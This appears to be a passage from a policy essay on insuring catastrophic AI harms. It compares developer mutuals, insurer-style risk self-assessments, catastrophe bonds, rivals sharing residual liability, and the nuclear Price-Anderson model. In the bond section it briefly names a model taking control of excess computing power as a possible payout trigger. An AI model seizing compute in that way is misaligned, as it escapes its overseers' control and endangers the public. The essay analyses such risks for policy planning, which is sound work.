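Suppose five developers each have a $20 billion reserve, and each puts another $10 billion into a mutual. The mutual covers up to $50 billion of any member's damages above its own reserve. If each developer has one incident every 50 years and damages follow the severity curve from the earlier example, the mutual would have to pay something about once in 100 years, and its full $50 billion about once in 200 years.

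Without the mutual, each developer would need another $50 billion to have the same cover, or $250 billion for all five. If each dollar costs eight cents a year to hold, the mutual reduces the group's annual cost from $20 billion to $4 billion. In the earlier example, two developers that pooled their risk needed more capital together than apart because nothing limited their losses. The mutual avoids this problem by paying at most $50 billion, which leaves the largest losses to the layers above.

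The saving depends on members suffering catastrophes at different times. If hackers find one method that defeats the safeguards of three developers, all three might claim at once, and the $50 billion fund would face up to $150 billion of claims. Even a single large claim would empty the fund, and members would then have to refill it just when customers and investors were losing confidence in AI.

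A developer that had used up its own reserve would bear only a fifth of the next $50 billion in losses and its four rivals would bear the rest, so it would have less reason to be careful about losses of that size. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the rivals understand the technology, and the mutual's contract could give its inspectors access to members' systems. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done.

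Developers would be reluctant to show their systems to a rival's engineers, so the inspectors would need to be the mutual's own staff as far as possible, with strict rules about what they could tell its board. Trout notes that American law already exempts insurers from much of competition law. Even so, a mutual could not arbitrarily shut a developer out. If cover were compulsory, exclusion would amount to a ban imposed by competitors. A developer that the mutual rejected should be able to appeal to the regulator.

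### Would a mutual's own assessment be easier to trust?

Insurers already write something like a bank's ICAAP, called an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). EU law requires it of most insurers, and American states require it of larger ones. The insurer lists its risks, estimates how much capital it needs, and checks whether it will keep meeting its legal requirements. In the EU, the insurer must also explain how far its risks differ from the assumptions in the standard capital formula. As with the ICAAP, the insurer's own estimate doesn't set its legal requirement, but an EU supervisor can require more capital if the formula fits the insurer badly enough.

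The ORSA is a closer model for AI developers than the ICAAP because an insurer's main risk is money it owes to other people. A developer can't record a liability for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and it doesn't know the most it could have to pay. An insurer that has sold a policy has a contract to account for, and it knows the most it could have to pay because the policy has a limit.

The EU requires insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, a less strict standard than the 1-in-1,000 usually applied to banks. For a single developer with an incident every 50 years, using the insurers' standard would reduce the worked example's $73 billion to about $3.6 billion. A government could adopt the insurers' process but choose a different percentile.

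The mutual's assessment would still depend on how often incidents happen. If each of five members has an incident every 50 years, the group's 1-in-200-year loss is $73 billion. The affected member's reserve pays the first $20 billion, so the mutual needs its full $50 billion. If each member has an incident every 500 years, the group's 1-in-200-year loss is only $1 billion. The members' own reserves would cover that, so the mutual would need no capital. Five developers would be no better able than one to tell which estimate is right.

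Some facts about a member's risk would be easier to verify because its rivals' money would be at stake. If one member hid a series of near misses, the others would pay too much for its risk, so they would want the mutual to search its records. They would also notice a weak safety argument sooner than a government official might.

Members of a mutual would argue about which of them was riskiest, but they would all benefit from a low estimate of the total risk. Holding $50 billion costs them $4 billion a year, and they would save money by agreeing that incidents are very rare. The approved German bank models had a similar weakness, since they ranked borrowers well but underestimated how many would default. A mutual therefore makes it easier to check one developer against another, but moves the problem of estimating the overall danger from the developer to the mutual.

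The regulator could set the mutual's total capital and let the members decide how to divide it. The regulator could also require the mutual to buy some of its cover from outside insurers, as nuclear mutuals do. Because outside insurers want a high price, they would have no reason to agree that the risk was negligible, but they might also charge too much.

### Borrowing from bond investors

A catastrophe bond replaces the insurer with investors. Under a plan in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high annual return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors would lose that amount. If no such catastrophe happened, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

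The authors assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and that they would demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain:

*annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The authors hope the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, partly because governments might make the bonds compulsory. At these rates, $20 billion of bonds would cost $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Holding a $20 billion reserve costs $1.6 billion in the earlier example, but the developer loses the reserve if a catastrophe happens.

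The main advantage of a bond is that the entity already holds the money, in safe assets that don't depend on any AI company's survival. A mutual or a rival developer might be unable to pay.

It is harder to decide when the entity should pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as a model taking control of more than a certain amount of computing power. Victims would get money sooner, but the bond might pay when nobody was hurt or fail to pay after terrible harm. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it. This combination seems best for a reserve rule, provided the money then goes to victims and not to the developer.

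To reward safety, the plan would charge developers less if they scored better on an independent index of safety practices. Whoever built the index would have to rely on the same unreliable evidence as a regulator. Bond investors could check the index before buying, but they would have no inspectors of their own. A catastrophe that cost bondholders money would probably also lower the price of AI shares, which makes the bonds less attractive. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would then have less reason to care how safe the developer was.

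The authors argue that even a failed attempt to sell a catastrophe bond would be useful, because it would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale might only show that investors don't understand the product. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more than the market does, so someone still has to do a costly risk assessment before selling a bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. For AI, they could add a small, dependable layer of cover, but they are unlikely to replace the mutual.

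### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers be required to pay the rest. American states use a similar system for insurers. If an insurer fails, a guaranty fund collects money from the others to pay its policyholders.

Each surviving developer would pay a share of the remaining loss in proportion to its risk score. Suppose $50 billion remains unpaid and the four surviving developers have scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10. They would pay $20 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. If the riskiest developer had halved its score to 20 beforehand, it would pay $12.5 billion instead of $20 billion.

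However, Friedman suggests calculating the score from inputs such as computing power, parameter count, and AI revenue, which mostly measure size. A developer could lower its score by shrinking, but not by improving its security, so the formula would need some measure of safety to create the incentive Friedman wants.

The proposal would also give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. If a rival has a 1% annual chance of leaving $50 billion unpaid, halving that chance saves the other four developers $250 million a year in expected payments. But if they share payments equally, each saves only $62.5 million, so none would spend more than that on monitoring alone. They would also need a legal right to inspect the rival. Friedman expects developers to respond by making safety agreements or by forming mutuals, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman would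 exempt the safety agreements from competition law if necessary. A regulator would have to make sure the developers discussed only safety, not prices.

Friedman considers the objection that developers will take more risks if rivals pay for some of the damage. The simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has lost everything, so its owners have as much at stake as they do today. Friedman also argues that the extra risk would fall on companies that can do something about it, whereas the public bears it now.

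Friedman worries, though, that bankruptcy could destroy a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. The law could therefore make rivals pay earlier in exceptional cases and treat the money as a loan. This exception looks dangerous because every failing developer would claim to be close to a discovery, and officials would have to judge the claim during a crisis.

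More seriously, the same catastrophe could leave the rivals short of money. If one of them fails too, the rest owe even more. A careful developer could go bankrupt because of a reckless one. Careful developers might also leave the industry or move abroad to avoid this risk, while the reckless ones stayed. A limit on each developer's share would reduce these dangers but leave more for the state to pay.

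Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on ordinary liability rules. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals face little risk of having to pay.

### The nuclear precedent and the state

The American nuclear industry has used several layers of coverage for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on terms that electricity companies could afford, and the current version lasts until 2065. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay about the first $500 million after an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion.

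The second amount changes with inflation and the number of reactors. After the nuclear regulator's 2023 adjustment, the operators owe up to about $158 million for each reactor, before a surcharge for legal costs. With around 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion. The operators pay this money after an accident and don't set it aside in advance. Annual instalments are limited to about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

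This layer resembles Friedman's proposal but limits each company's share. Every operator has a reason to care about the others' safety, and one accident elsewhere is unlikely to bankrupt a well-run company. AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. To raise $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. The largest developers could afford that today, but might not be able to after a catastrophe.

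Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. The act limits what the industry owes and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for losses above that limit. Victims of a very large accident therefore have a promise that Congress will respond, but no guaranteed sum.

CSIS notes that Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors, at known locations, under one federal regulator. Frontier developers are also few, but copies of a released model can be on thousands of computers that no inspector knows about.

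A state guarantee is a subsidy if developers don't pay for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this created moral hazard, and contrast it with Price-Anderson, which has made the government a small profit. A government could also charge AI developers for a guarantee. On the earlier severity curve, with one incident every 50 years, covering damages between $150 billion and $200 billion would cost the government about $31 million a year per developer on average. With one incident every ten years, it would cost about $157 million. The government could also make security measures and outside testing a condition of the guarantee, and might share summary results from classified tests with insurers.

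Victims of a national disaster usually expect the government to help, and developers and their lenders may already count on that help. Some people will object that any guarantee encourages recklessness, but a written one with a price and a limit at least lets the government ask for something in return.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme for AI now and introduce it in stages. Terrorism insurance shows the risk of waiting. The loss of terrorism cover after September 2001 stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft, because many loans required such cover, and Congress had to design its response under pressure. Britain had also acted late, setting up its terrorism pool in 1993 only after bombings in London had driven insurers out of the market.

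Even the state's layer needs a limit. If a pandemic cost $16 trillion, the government would have to raise the money from people who were almost all victims themselves. It could move losses from the worst-affected families to less affected ones, but the country would still bear the cost.
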